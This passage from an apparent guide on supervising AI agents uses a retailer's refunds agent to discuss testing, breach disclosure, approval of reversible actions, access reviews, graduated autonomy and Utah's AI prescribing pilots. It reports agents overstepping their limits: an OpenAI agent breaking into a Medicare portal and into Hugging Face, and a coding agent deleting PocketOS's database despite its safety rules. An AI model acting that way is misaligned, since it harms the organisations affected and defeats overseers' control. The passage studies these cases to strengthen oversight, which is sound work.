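A correction has to address the cause of the error. A new instruction would not fix the gift refunds, because the agent already selects the right card and the tool does not use that selection. Even where instructions do apply, they are the weakest protection. Crane says that PocketOS had configured explicit safety rules for its agent, and the deletion happened anyway.

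Any of these changes can cause new errors, so each needs a regression test, which reruns old cases with known answers. The retailer could replay the 150 misdirected refunds in a test system, along with several hundred ordinary ones and all the replacement-card cases it can find. The misdirected refunds show whether the change works, and the other cases show whether it has broken something.

Each case needs repeated runs when the correction depends on the model's behaviour. If a new instruction still fails one time in ten on a certain request, the agent has a 90 per cent chance of passing one run, a 59 per cent chance of passing five in a row and only a 4 per cent chance of passing 30 in a row. Jarmak therefore recommends repeated trials as a condition of release. The misdirected cases should stay in the test set permanently, so that if a later update to the payment tool brings the fault back,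 the engineer finds it before customers do.

### The Medicare breach and late notification

Sometimes only people outside the organisation can repair the effects of an error, and they can't start until someone tells them. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After it failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it broke into a Medicare statistics portal that belongs to Services Australia, the agency responsible for the country's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the dates from documents that the government released to parliament:

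| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent retrieves public and non-public files | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox for tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness in the portal | 88 |

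OpenAI found the breach through a review of billions of past agent runs. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) cites the company as saying it began this review after one of its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July. According to iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, OpenAI didn't notice that intrusion for a week either.

Better monitoring might have shortened the first 54 days. The next 29 days are harder to defend, because OpenAI already knew. The company says it had meant to finish investigating before giving the Australian agencies a full account, but accepts that it should have told them what it knew earlier. Early findings are often wrong, which is a reason to wait, but Services Australia didn't need a full explanation to start closing the hole, and another attacker could have used it in the meantime.

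The damage appears to have been small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or deleted anything. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the direct implications "minor" (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). He objected to the delay, which he called "way too long" (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). PM&C's official inquiry, *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, judged both the timing and the method of disclosure inadequate and recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting with a deadline. The government now plans a regulator that could penalise AI companies for failing to report cybersecurity incidents quickly.

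Organisations of all kinds, not only AI companies, seem to delay reporting bad news, which is the best argument for a fixed deadline. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* describes an audit of 165 data breaches that Services Australia reported to the privacy regulator over seven years. The agency reported 117 of them at least 50 days after learning of them.

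The retailer could give itself two days to notify recipients. It could first tell them briefly that their refund went to the wrong card and that the money is on its way, and explain more fully later. It should also notify buyers within two days, because they are then less likely to have spent the money.

### Whether reversible actions need approval

Much guidance, including IMDA's, asks for human approval of irreversible actions. Letting reversible actions go ahead without approval can save time, because approval takes a few minutes for every action, while undoing takes time only for the wrong ones. But this assumes that someone notices the error in time, that undo works, and that nobody has relied on the result meanwhile.

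People often notice errors too late. OpenAI took nearly eight weeks to find the Medicare breach, and *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports two further incidents that the company rated critical but did not discover or disclose until months later. If nobody noticed a deletion made on Friday evening, even Railway's 48-hour delay would expire on Sunday evening. An action is reversible only while its undo window lasts, so the retailer should compare that window with how long it usually takes to notice errors.

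An undo option can also fail when someone needs it. PocketOS's database was recoverable, but for most of a weekend nobody managed to recover it. The retailer is relying on buyers' goodwill to get its money back, and some will have closed the card or will not reply.

The easiest assumption to overlook is that nobody will have relied on the result before it is corrected. Railway restored the bookings on Sunday, but people at the rental counters needed them on Saturday. A gift recipient who gave up on her refund may have borrowed money to buy another kettle. Paying her later corrects the account but doesn't leave her as well off as if she had been paid on time.

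These failures don't mean that a person should approve everything, since reviewers miss many errors too. They mean that undo reduces the expected loss without removing it, and the retailer can estimate how much remains. Let d be the chance that someone notices an error in time, s the chance that undo then works, u the cost of trying and L the loss if the error stands. The average loss from an error is

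du + (1 − ds)L.

If e is the chance of an error and r the share of errors that reviewers catch, approval is worth its cost when that cost is below

e × r × (du + (1 − ds)L).

Suppose an agent is wrong in 2 per cent of cases and reviewers catch 65 per cent of its errors before they take effect. Of the errors that do take effect, half are noticed in time to try undoing them, which costs $10 and works 80 per cent of the time. If an error would lose $120, the possibility of undoing it reduces the average loss to $77. Requiring approval then saves about $1.00 a case, less than the $1.50 cost of three minutes of a reviewer's time. If errors couldn't be undone, approval would save $1.56, slightly more than it costs. If an error would lose $1,000, approval saves nearly $8 a case even when undo works just as often, so a large action may warrant approval even if it is reversible.

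The formula leaves out harm to people who relied on the result, unless the retailer includes it in L, and later payment can't fully make up for some of that harm. The claim is safest for actions whose results stay inside the retailer for a while, such as drafting a reply or labelling a case. The retailer can make other actions more like these by delaying their effects. For example, it can hold a gift refund for a day before the money leaves the bank, so that an automated check has time to compare the two cards, and hold the buyer's email until then too.

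Before exempting any action from approval, the retailer should practice reversing it. Someone could send a small payment to the wrong test account, ask a colleague without warning to recover it, and time the whole process. If recovery takes two days but the bank allows cancellation for only one, the retailer should treat the payment as irreversible when deciding whether it needs approval.

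## Periodic reviews of what an agent can access

An access review starts from what the refunds agent could do, while sampling, performance review and error correction all start from something it has done. The agent might decide refunds perfectly for a year while being able to change prices on the retailer's website, and no sample of refunds would reveal this. An access review would not have found the 150 customers whom the agent wrongly refused, because it refused them using only permissions it needed for its work.

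### Identity, credentials and permissions

An identity is the account a system uses to recognise the agent, such as "refunds-agent-01". A credential, such as a password or an API token, proves that a request comes from that account. A permission is something the account may do, such as read an order. Least privilege is the principle that an account should have only the permissions its job requires.

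Anyone who holds a valid credential can use the account's permissions. For example, a thief who copies the agent's payment token can send refunds without involving the agent. Least privilege therefore limits the damage from theft as well as from the agent's mistakes.

Suppose the retailer saves time by letting the agent use the returns manager's login. The agent can do whatever she can, including approve refunds above $200, and its actions appear in the logs under her name. If she gains access to payroll, so does the agent. When she leaves and the IT department closes her account, the agent loses its access and refunds stop.

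A shared account causes different problems. If the agent, the stock system and two engineers all use one account, nobody can tell from the log which of them changed a customer's record. The retailer also can't take a permission away from the agent without taking it from the others. Giving the agent its own identity solves both problems, but the retailer also needs to record who owns it. Otherwise, nobody may know in two years whether "refunds-agent-01" should still exist.

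### Who owns agent identity

Many organisations haven't given their agents separate identities. Baron (2026), in *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI*, surveyed 228 IT and security professionals for the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit body. Aembit, which sells software for controlling agents' access, paid for the survey and helped to write the questions. Respondents could give several answers, and 36 per cent said that agents had dedicated identities, 43 per cent that agents used shared accounts, and 31 per cent that agents worked under an employee's identity.

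Organisations differed in which department was in charge of agents' identity and access. Security teams led in 28 per cent of organisations, developers in 21 per cent, IT in 19 per cent and identity specialists in 9 per cent, while another 9 per cent had no clear owner. In another Alliance survey, Strata Identity (2026) reports 39 per cent for security, 32 per cent for IT and 13 per cent for AI teams. Strata Identity, which also sells identity software, commissioned that survey in September and October 2025, a few months before Aembit's. The two surveys seem to have offered different answer options, so the figures are poor evidence of a change over time.

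Which department is in charge may not matter much if every agent has a named owner. Only 18 per cent of Baron's respondents hold business or product owners responsible when an agent does something unintended, which is more worrying because these owners are the most likely to know whether the agent still needs its access.

The headline result of the Cloud Security Alliance's survey, *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), is weaker than the title suggests. The title refers to the 68 per cent who did not say they could tell AI agents from humans "very clearly", and some of them may be able to do it fairly well.

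### How permissions accumulate

An agent usually accumulates excess permissions over time. In March, the retailer finds that store-credit letters are going to old addresses, so an engineer gives the refunds agent permission to edit customer addresses, intending it to last a weekend, and forgets to revoke it. In May, the agent gets a search tool that can read ten years of orders, although it needs only two. In July, the manager who knew about both changes moves to another department, and her successor takes over a working agent without a list of what it can access. In August, the marketing team lets the refunds agent request vouchers from the marketing agent.

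People add permissions promptly to solve problems they have noticed, but put off removing them because removal brings no visible benefit and might break something. Microsoft's *Design Identity Governance Access Controls for Agents* gives similar causes, including people who leave without handing over responsibility for an agent and access that continues without review.

This gets worse when agents use identities that belong to people or other systems. About half of Baron's respondents said that agents at least sometimes inherit access intended for a person or another system. In addition, 74 per cent agreed that agents often receive more access than they need, though most of them agreed only "somewhat", and the survey did not measure the agents' actual permissions.

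Delegation is the hardest cause to spot because it combines agents' permissions. Suppose the refunds agent can read customers' addresses but can write only to the customer in the current case. The marketing agent can email anyone but can't read orders. If the refunds agent can give the marketing agent instructions, together they can send a customer's address to a stranger, though neither agent's list of permissions shows this.

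An agent can also become able to do more with the same permissions. Microsoft points out that agents can gain new capabilities as models and workflows change. For example, a new model that writes better database queries may extract far more information from the same search tool.

### A review of the refunds agent

The reviewer should be someone who didn't set up the agent, perhaps from the security team. She first has each system list what "refunds-agent-01" may do, since the agent's configuration file shows only what its engineer intended. She then checks every tool and other agent it can call, and records what each could do on its behalf. She also searches the files it can read for stray credentials, like the token PocketOS's coding agent found.

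Next, she compares the list with 90 days of logs and asks the owner to justify each permission. The result might look like this:

| Permission | Source | Use in 90 days | Owner's reason | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read orders and customer records | Original setup | Every case | Every decision needs them | Keep |
| Send refunds | Original setup | Daily | This is the agent's job | Keep, with the $200 limit |
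| Edit customer addresses | Temporary fix in March | None | None | Remove |
| Search ten years of orders | Search tool | Orders from the past two years only | Older orders are never eligible | Limit to two years |
| Create vouchers | Marketing agent | 6 times | Not part of the role | Remove |
| Cancel a whole day's refunds | Original setup | None | Needed if a fault misdirects payments | Move to the duty manager |

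Reviewers can't make these decisions from the logs alone. The agent used its access to vouchers, but nobody had given it that job. Somebody may also need to cancel a day's refunds, even though the agent didn't do so in this period. If that need arises about once a year at random, there is a 78 per cent chance that it won't arise in a given 90 days. The agent doesn't have to hold such a permission permanently, and a person can use it when needed.

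An engineer then removes the rejected permissions and tries each action under the agent's identity to check that it now fails, using a dummy customer record in the live system. An attempt may still succeed if an open session keeps its old permissions, or if the agent has the same permission through a group. The engineer should also replay a few dozen ordinary refunds to check that the agent can still do its job.

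Finally, the reviewer records each decision with the reason, the name of the person who made it and the result of the test. The reasons for keeping a permission are especially useful. If the owner keeps one "for the Christmas rush", the next reviewer can check in January whether the agent used it.

### How long an excess permission lasts

If the retailer reviews access every 90 days, an excess permission can last up to 90 days, depending on how soon the next review comes. If excess permissions arise at random times, they last 45 days on average.

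This assumes that the review catches everything. If each review catches a share d of the excess permissions, those it misses wait another full cycle. With a cycle of T days, the average becomes

T/2 + T × (1 − d)/d.

When reviews catch half of the excess permissions, each one lasts 45 + 90 = 135 days on average. Doubling the frequency of these reviews would reduce this to 67.5 days, but a thorough review every 90 days would reduce it to 45, so the retailer gains more from improving the reviews than from holding them twice as often. The formula likely underestimates how long excess permissions last under careless reviewers, because someone who has approved a permission once will probably approve it again.

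### Whether periodic review is worth doing

Critics of periodic review argue that agents change too quickly for a quarterly list, and that reviewers approve the list without reading it. Experiments on action approval make the second complaint plausible, though they didn't test access reviews. The retailer could measure how often its reviewers miss mistakes by planting errors in the list, such as a permission to read payroll that the agent doesn't hold.

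Microsoft offers an AI product, the Access Review Agent, as a way to "move beyond checklist-based reviews". The product gathers information and recommends decisions, but the human reviewer makes the final one, according to Daily.Entra.News' *Microsoft Entra Documentation Changes* (2025). It could save an owner from searching through logs, but an owner who automatically accepts every recommendation is still approving access without reviewing it.

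The more radical alternative is to grant access for one task at a time. When the $64 kettle case opens, the harness could obtain a credential that reads that customer's order, pays up to $64 to the original card and expires after five minutes. Anyone who stole the credential could take at most $64. In Baron's survey, 32 per cent of respondents chose short-lived, per-task access as one of the capabilities that would most help them use more agents safely.

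At 10,000 cases a week, people can't approve these grants one by one, so a rule has to issue them. If the rule wrongly includes permission to edit addresses, a busy agent will have that permission nearly all the time until somebody reviews the rule, even though each credential lasts only five minutes.

The best argument for periodic review is that somebody has to ask whether the purpose of the agent's access still exists. A rule can confirm that a refund case is open, but not whether the retailer still wants an agent to decide such cases or whether a contract with an outside supplier has ended.

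Triggered reviews take place when the model, a tool, the owner or the task changes. They find excess permissions sooner than periodic reviews do, because most excess permissions arise from a change that somebody made. But they depend on somebody recording the change, and a permission can also gradually stop being needed without any event to trigger a review.

| | Periodic review | Triggered review | Per-task access |
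|---|---|---|---|
| How long excess access lasts | 45 days on average with a thorough 90-day review | A few days after a recorded change | Minutes, unless the issuing rule is too broad |
| Whether anyone reconsiders the purpose | Yes, if the owner must justify it | Usually only the part that changed | No |
| Main weakness | Careless approval | Changes that nobody records | Mistakes in the issuing rule |

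The methods work better together. Suppose that 80 per cent of excess permissions follow a recorded change and a triggered review removes them within three days. If a thorough review every six months catches the rest after 90 days on average, the overall average is

0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 90 = 20.4 days,

less than half the 45 days that quarterly reviews achieve alone. The combination remains better as long as triggers catch more than about 52 per cent of excess permissions. The retailer could therefore hold fewer scheduled reviews and spend longer on each. It could reserve per-task credentials for payments and customer records, where a stolen credential would do the most harm.

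### Sponsors and expiring access at Microsoft

Microsoft Entra Agent ID, which became generally available in April 2026, combines several of these methods. It extends the system that many organisations use to manage employees' accounts. Microsoft requires each new agent identity to have a sponsor, a person or group that is responsible for the agent's purpose and decides whether it still needs its access. An agent can also have an owner, a technical administrator who manages its settings and credentials. For the refunds agent, the returns manager would be the sponsor and the engineer would be the owner.

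A sponsor can disable an agent but cannot re-enable it, according to a September 2026 correction to the documentation described in Daily.Entra.News' *Agent Owners Sponsors Managers* (2026). This seems sensible because the returns manager can stop the agent in an emergency without technical help, while restarting it requires a second person.

Agents can receive permissions in an access package, a bundle with an approval process and an end date. Microsoft notifies the sponsor as the date approaches. The sponsor can request an extension, which may need new approval, or do nothing and let the access end. The agent can also request a package, so the retailer should make sure a person approves such requests.

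A permission with an expiry date ends unless somebody asks to keep it, whereas in an ordinary review it may stay in place because an inattentive sponsor doesn't object. The sponsor can still get into the habit of extending everything. And if she misses the notice while on holiday, the refunds agent will lose its access and customers will wait for their money, so the agent should have at least two sponsors.

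Access packages can't give agents SAP roles, SharePoint site roles or certain application roles, so the retailer has to review those separately. Microsoft's *Create Access Packages for Agent Resource Assignments* warns that permissions an administrator grants directly have no expiry date.

If a sponsor leaves the organisation, the system transfers sponsorship to that person's manager, according to Microsoft's *Manage agent identities in your organization*. This keeps a name on the record, but the manager may know nothing about the agent. *Control 2.26*, a detailed guide to using Agent ID in financial firms, gives inconsistent advice about what should happen next. It requires immediate suspension of the most sensitive agents when a sponsor leaves, but its setup instructions advise against disabling the agent by default. The retailer could keep its refund agent running and give the new sponsor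 a week to complete a full access review.

The same guide says that the sponsor and a compliance officer should review the most sensitive agents every quarter, and that access should be removed if they don't. Microsoft staff said in May 2026 that organisations still regularly confirmed their agents by hand (Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft has since documented a preview feature that requires sponsors to reconfirm agents periodically, according to Daily.Entra.News' *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*. A separate preview policy disables agents after 90 days of inactivity, but it would not catch an active agent with too many permissions.

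### The Salesloft Drift theft

Drift is a chat agent that companies put on their websites to answer visitors. It held tokens that let it use those companies' accounts on other services, including Salesforce, where many businesses keep customer records. In 2025, intruders got into the GitHub account of Drift's owner, Salesloft, and later took the tokens from Drift's cloud storage, according to the company's statement in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*.

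*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) dates the thefts of customer data from 8 August to at least 18 August. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. The thieves used the chat agent's tokens directly, so the agent made no wrong decision, and a reviewer reading samples of its conversations would have found nothing unusual.

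Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, was using Drift at the time. The thieves first logged in to its Salesforce system on 12 August, spent several days exploring it, and on 17 August copied the text of its support cases in just over three minutes. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on 20 August, but Cloudflare learned of the theft only on 23 August. It found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen text and replaced them all (Cloudflare, 2025).

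Reviewers who asked only whether Cloudflare still needed Drift would have kept the connection. Checking Drift's permissions would have been more likely to help. Anyone holding the token could list every type of record and export the support cases in bulk, and it is hard to see why a website chat would need to do that. A narrower token might still have exposed some cases, since the chat agent presumably needed access to a few.

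SpyCloud's *Salesloft Drift Incident* describes a clearer failure. The security company was a former customer of Salesloft and Drift, yet the connection to its Salesforce system was still live. Any review of the connection's purpose should have ended it. A quarterly review might still have come too late for a customer that cancelled in July, but a check triggered by the cancellation would have worked.

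Short-lived credentials would have given only limited protection. After the theft, Cloudflare decided to replace the credentials for such connections every week. The thieves waited about four and a half days between their first login and the main theft, so a weekly replacement on a random day would have had roughly a 65 per cent chance of falling between the two. However, they could have moved faster, or taken the new credential too if they still had access to Drift's storage. They had also stolen refresh tokens, which can be used to obtain new access tokens when the old ones expire.

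Okta, another identity company, stopped the thieves with a network restriction rather than a review or an expiry date. It accepted Drift's token only from approved network addresses, according to Okta's *The Salesloft incident*. Many companies skip this restriction because it is laborious to set up and requires help from each supplier, according to CyberScoop. An access review could still cover where each credential works as well as what it permits. The restriction should be easier to set up for the refunds agent than for Drift, because all of the agent's requests come from the retailer's own servers.

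## How oversight changes as the agent's role changes

In an access review, the owner decides whether the refunds agent should keep its permissions. She will also have to decide whether to give it more, because people soon find new jobs for an agent that works well. Suppose the retailer receives 20 warranty claims a week for products that fail after the return period. The agent recommends a repair, a replacement or a refund, and a reviewer approves or rejects each recommendation. After the agent has handled ordinary refunds well for a year, the head of customer service proposes letting it settle warranty claims by itself.

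Graduated autonomy is one way to make such decisions. The agent starts each kind of work under close supervision, which people loosen as it builds a good record and tighten again if the record gets worse. More than 100 AI specialists from 13 countries endorsed this approach in a consensus document drawn up in Singapore in 2026. They want developers to relax approval requirements based on an agent's performance rather than by default.

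### A separate record for each kind of action

Jarmak recommends widening an agent's authority one step at a time within a defined class of action, with no evidence passing from one class to another. The retailer's plan might look like this:

| Kind of action | Oversight now | Next step after a good record | What tightens it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds up to $200 | Weekly random sample | A smaller sample | An alarm on the control chart |
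| Refunds from $200 to $300 | Approval | Payment after an hour's delay, then review of every case | One in 50 wrong |
| Warranty claims | Approval | The agent settles claims under $100; reviewers read them all afterwards | Two wrong settlements in a month |
| Refunding every buyer of a recalled product | Approval by the owner | None | Not applicable |

Tightening should be quicker than loosening. A few clean weeks prove little, but one serious error can justify restoring approval while somebody investigates.

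However, the retailer can't go back to approving every common action. Approving all 20 warranty claims takes an hour a week, while approving all 10,000 refunds would take 500 hours. To tighten oversight of ordinary refunds, the retailer has to check a larger sample, lower the limit or give the agent fewer cases. The owner should decide which of these to use before she needs them.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

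Utah is using a schedule of this kind in medicine. On 5 October 2026 it began a one-year pilot in which software from Nolla Health issues adults first prescriptions for creams and other topical acne treatments through an app. The software uses facial photographs and clinical data to choose among preapproved treatments, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). It can't prescribe oral medicines or treat severe acne.

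| Stage | Patients | What the physician does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Approves each prescription before the patient receives it |
| 2 | Up to the 500th | Reviews prescriptions daily, after the software has issued them |
| 3 | All later patients | Reviews a sample each week |

ASCO AI in Oncology describes the second stage as covering 500 patients, which could mean that it ends at the 600th.

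The first stage is action approval, and the other two are after-the-fact review. Utah may soon write a similar distinction into law. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), a draft the state published in November 2026 defines meaningful review as a licensed provider's evaluation of the specific output for the specific patient before it reaches that patient. By that definition, only Nolla's first 100 patients get meaningful review.

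The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) allows Nolla to offer only the services in its proposal, and all parties must sign any amendment. A good record with creams therefore won't automatically allow the company's software to prescribe tablets. Nolla also may not disclaim liability for harm that the software's output causes.

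An earlier pilot, which began in January 2026, lets software from Doctronic renew existing prescriptions. It covers 192 drugs for conditions such as diabetes and depression, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. Under Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), physicians check renewals for the first 250 patients before the pharmacy receives them, and for the next 1,000 patients after it does. They then review 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month.

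Nolla's acne software needs only 100 approved patients even though it starts new treatments, while software that continues a clinician's treatment needs 250. The likely justification is that a wrong acne cream usually does less harm than a wrong dose of diabetes medicine, and that Nolla's software has fewer treatments to choose from.

After about three months, Doctronic's software was still in the first phase, with no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. On 20 April, the state's medical licensing board nevertheless recommended in a letter that the state suspend the pilot (Hooper Lundy, *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*). Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to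 Board Concerns* (2026). The state let the pilot continue.

Patient numbers alone are a poor basis for moving to the next phase, since the software could reach its 250th patient with a bad record. Doctronic's agreement lists measures for each phase, including how often physicians agree with the software and how often pharmacists refer a renewal to a physician, but the list sets no pass mark for any of them. The state can end the pilot at any time, which gives it strong power to tighten oversight. Still, a pass mark agreed beforehand would make it easier to keep the software in the first phase when everyone is keen to move on.

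### What 100 or 500 clean cases rule out

The 3/n rule from the discussion of sampling shows how much each pilot could prove if no serious errors turned up. The last column gives the chance of that result if one prescription in 1,000 is seriously wrong.

| Clean cases | Error rate ruled out with 95% confidence | Chance of missing a 1-in-1,000 error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Above 3% | 90% |
| 250 | Above 1.2% | 78% |
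| 500 | Above 0.6% | 61% |
| 1,250 | Above 0.24% | 29% |

A hundred cases with no errors found are therefore enough to rule out frequent errors, but not rare, serious ones. If physicians notice only half of the errors, the rates in the middle column double. Some errors also become apparent only after the review, for example through a skin reaction three weeks later.

A run with no disputed prescriptions is unlikely. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96 per cent of the software's recommendations in real cases. If they disagree with 4 per cent, about four of the first 100 patients will have a disputed prescription, and the chance of having none is under 2 per cent. Many disputes will be reasonable differences between clinicians. Somebody has to decide in advance which disputes count as errors, or a company that wants to reach the next stage can call every awkward case a difference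 of opinion. Doctronic used a published scale of medical risk to rate its disagreements, and rated none above "minor-to-moderate". The method is sensible, but the ratings would be more credible if someone outside the company had made them.

The pilot's first phase requires 250 patients across 192 drugs, an average of little more than one patient per drug, so a phase without errors could still miss a fault with one particular drug. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* describes the requirement as 250 renewals in each class of drug, which would be much stronger evidence, but the agreement requires 250 patients in all.

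Evidence also accumulates more slowly once sampling begins. If Doctronic's software handled 1,000 renewals a month, physicians would review 50 to 100 of them. Finding no errors in a month would rule out only error rates above 3 to 6 per cent, so physicians could take several months to notice a moderate decline in accuracy.

### The argument from a good record

The refunds agent's good record justifies letting it settle warranty claims only if the record is accurate, covers the new task, comes from the same system and contains enough cases.

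Even correct figures can make an agent look more accurate than it is if they include its reviewers' corrections. Suppose 10 per cent of the agent's warranty recommendations are wrong and reviewers stop 65 per cent of those. The retailer's files will then show an error rate of 3.5 per cent for settled claims. If the retailer removes the reviewers because of this good result, the rate will almost triple, to 10 per cent. The retailer should therefore score the agent's recommendations as they stood before reviewers changed them, and correct the score for errors that reviewers miss.

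The head of customer service is relying mostly on evidence from ordinary refunds, which involve checking dates, prices and photographs. In a warranty claim, the agent has to judge whether a motor failed because of a defect or because somebody ran it without water. People who handle difficult refunds well can probably learn to do this quickly. It is risky to assume the same of agents because, as Reid and colleagues point out, their abilities are jagged, meaning they can be very good in one area and poor in another.

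Doctronic's application to Utah has a similar gap. It cites a study of 500 urgent-care consultations in which the software's treatment plans matched clinicians' in 99.2 per cent of cases, though its leading diagnosis matched in only 81 per cent. Renewing a prescription requires different work, including checking the current dose, new side effects and interactions with other drugs. The study was a fair reason to begin a supervised pilot but a weak reason to shorten one. Jarmak's rule that evidence from one class should not be used for another seems right for deciding when to end supervision, but too strict for deciding whether to start a trial.

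Giving an agent more authority can change the cases it receives, even within one kind of case. If the agent starts paying refunds up to $300 without approval, fraudsters who discover this will claim $299. The agent's earlier record contains few such claims because they would have gone to a reviewer.

Whether the record comes from the same system is partly a matter of degree. Changing the agent's model, harness or tools can alter its decisions, and so can slightly rewording its instructions. An agent that saves notes between cases can change without anyone updating it. But if every edit, even a spelling correction, invalidated a year's record, no agent could earn more autonomy. The retailer therefore needs a test that shows whether a change has affected the agent's decisions.

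Finally, warranty claims are too rare to provide enough evidence. The retailer wants to be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of decisions are wrong. That requires 300 claims with no errors, which takes 15 weeks at 20 claims a week. If a new model arrives every two months, each version handles only about 175 claims. Even with no errors, that is enough to rule out only error rates above 1.7 per cent, so the agent never meets the standard.

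A zero-error rule would also reject many good agents. An agent with a true error rate of 0.5 per cent has only a 22 per cent chance of getting through 300 cases without a mistake. Allowing some errors is fairer but takes longer:

| Errors allowed | Cases needed to show a rate below 1% | Weeks at 20 a week |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 15 |
| 1 | 473 | 24 |
| 2 | 628 | 31 |

The retailer must choose the number of allowed errors before it starts counting. Otherwise it can keep extending the trial after each mistake until the result looks good enough.

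For warranty claims, it makes sense to keep approval, since it takes an hour a week and replacing it would take months. But the agent handles about 2,000 disputed deliveries a week, so reviewers can collect 300 cases in a day or two, and the owner can focus on whether the record is accurate and comes from the same system.

### Requalification after a change

After a change that makes the earlier record unreliable, the agent should requalify. How much testing it needs depends on what changed:

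| Change | Test before release | Closer checks afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| New model | Replay several hundred old cases of each kind, some of them repeatedly | A larger sample of every kind of case, and a lower refund limit |
| New instruction | Replay the cases it concerns and a random set of others | A larger sample of the affected cases |
| New or updated tool | Compare the tool's results with an independent record, such as the bank's | Every result on the first day |
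| New workload, such as furniture | Give the agent invented or borrowed cases, since the retailer has no old ones | Approval of each case until a record exists |

Changes in workload are the easiest to overlook because nobody updates the software. If the retailer starts selling furniture, the agent's model and instructions may stay the same, but its track record includes no refunds for damaged furniture.

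To evaluate a new model, Jarmak recommends comparing two systems case by case. The retailer can have the new model decide a week's 10,000 requests in parallel with the old one, without letting it send any money. Suppose the models disagree about whether to pay in 300 cases. Reviewers can read these in 15 hours, without knowing which model gave which answer, and might find the new model right in 180 and the old model right in 120.

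The models made the same decision in each of the other 9,700 cases, so they were either both right or both wrong. The difference in their error rates therefore comes entirely from the 300 cases where they disagreed. The new model makes 60 fewer errors per 10,000 cases, an improvement of 0.6 percentage points. A reviewer who estimated each model's error rate from a separate random sample would need thousands of cases to detect this difference reliably.

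The comparison can't reveal errors that both models make, so the weekly random sample is still necessary. The comparison also can't show how customers would have answered the new model's questions, because they saw only the old model's. The owner should look at where the new model did worse. If 90 of its 120 mistakes involve disputed deliveries, she can give it the simple returns and leave disputed deliveries with the old model.

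Once the new model passes these tests, the retailer could still start it one level of autonomy below the old model, and raise it after 300 satisfactory live cases of each kind. That would take a day or two for common refunds and 15 weeks for warranty claims. The change of model should also trigger an access review.

### When the supplier withdraws a model

The retailer can postpone most changes until it has tested them, but it can't postpone a supplier's withdrawal of a model. Suppose the supplier gives two months' notice. The engineer could spend the first two weeks replaying old cases on the replacement and the next two running it alongside the old model. That would leave a month to move live cases across gradually before the old model is withdrawn.

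The supplier will retire the old model on the date it chose, even if the replacement fails on some kinds of case. If it does fail, the owner has to send those cases to people, use another model or let customers wait. Running out of time doesn't justify giving the replacement the old model's permissions, because a deadline is not evidence that the replacement works well enough.

The retailer may not be able to send the cases to people at short notice. Reviewing 2,000 disputed deliveries a week at six minutes each takes 200 hours, more than all four reviewers work. The retailer could keep a second supplier's model ready by running it on old cases every month. It could also host a model itself, which no supplier could switch off, but that model would need more maintenance and might perform worse.

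### Actions that always need approval

Some actions should need approval no matter how good the agent's record is. Jarmak calls for a permanent minimum set of such actions, which would still need approval as the agent gains authority in stages.

The retailer's recall refunds show why. About once a month, a manufacturer recalls a product and the agent prepares refunds for everyone who bought it, typically $400,000 in total. After two years without an error, the agent has a record of 24 cases, which rules out only error rates above about 12 per cent. Checking the list of buyers takes the owner an hour, and no record the agent could realistically build would justify skipping that check.

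Permanent approval is therefore most useful for actions that are rare, high-stakes and hard to reverse. It also protects against an agent that performs well on small cases but fails on large ones. The failure may be accidental, an attacker may have waited for a large case, or training may have given the agent an undesirable goal that ordinary cases don't bring out. A record of small cases can't distinguish these agents from a reliable one. Some decisions also need an accountable person, however accurate the software is.

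The main objection to requiring human approval is that people are poor at approving things, as the Claude Code experiment showed. If agents become more accurate than their approvers, compulsory approval could make decisions worse. This objection is strong when people have a long list of approvals to get through, but weaker when they have one unusual decision a month, with the evidence and an hour to read it. The retailer can also run an automated check.

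The retailer may remove even a permanent requirement if the action becomes easier to reverse, for instance because the bank starts holding large batches for two days. A long run of good results is not a sufficient reason. The owner should also review the list every year and remove approvals that no longer prevent anything.

For the most dangerous actions, banning the agent from acting can be safer than requiring human approval, because a tired reviewer can't approve a banned action by mistake. Doctronic's software can't renew prescriptions for controlled substances at all, and the Utah office reports that hard stops enforce this.

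### The comparison with an employee on probation

Managers often compare a new agent to an employee on probation. This helps them remember that someone has to supervise the agent, and to start with narrow duties, check the work closely and gather evidence over several months instead of trusting an impressive demonstration.

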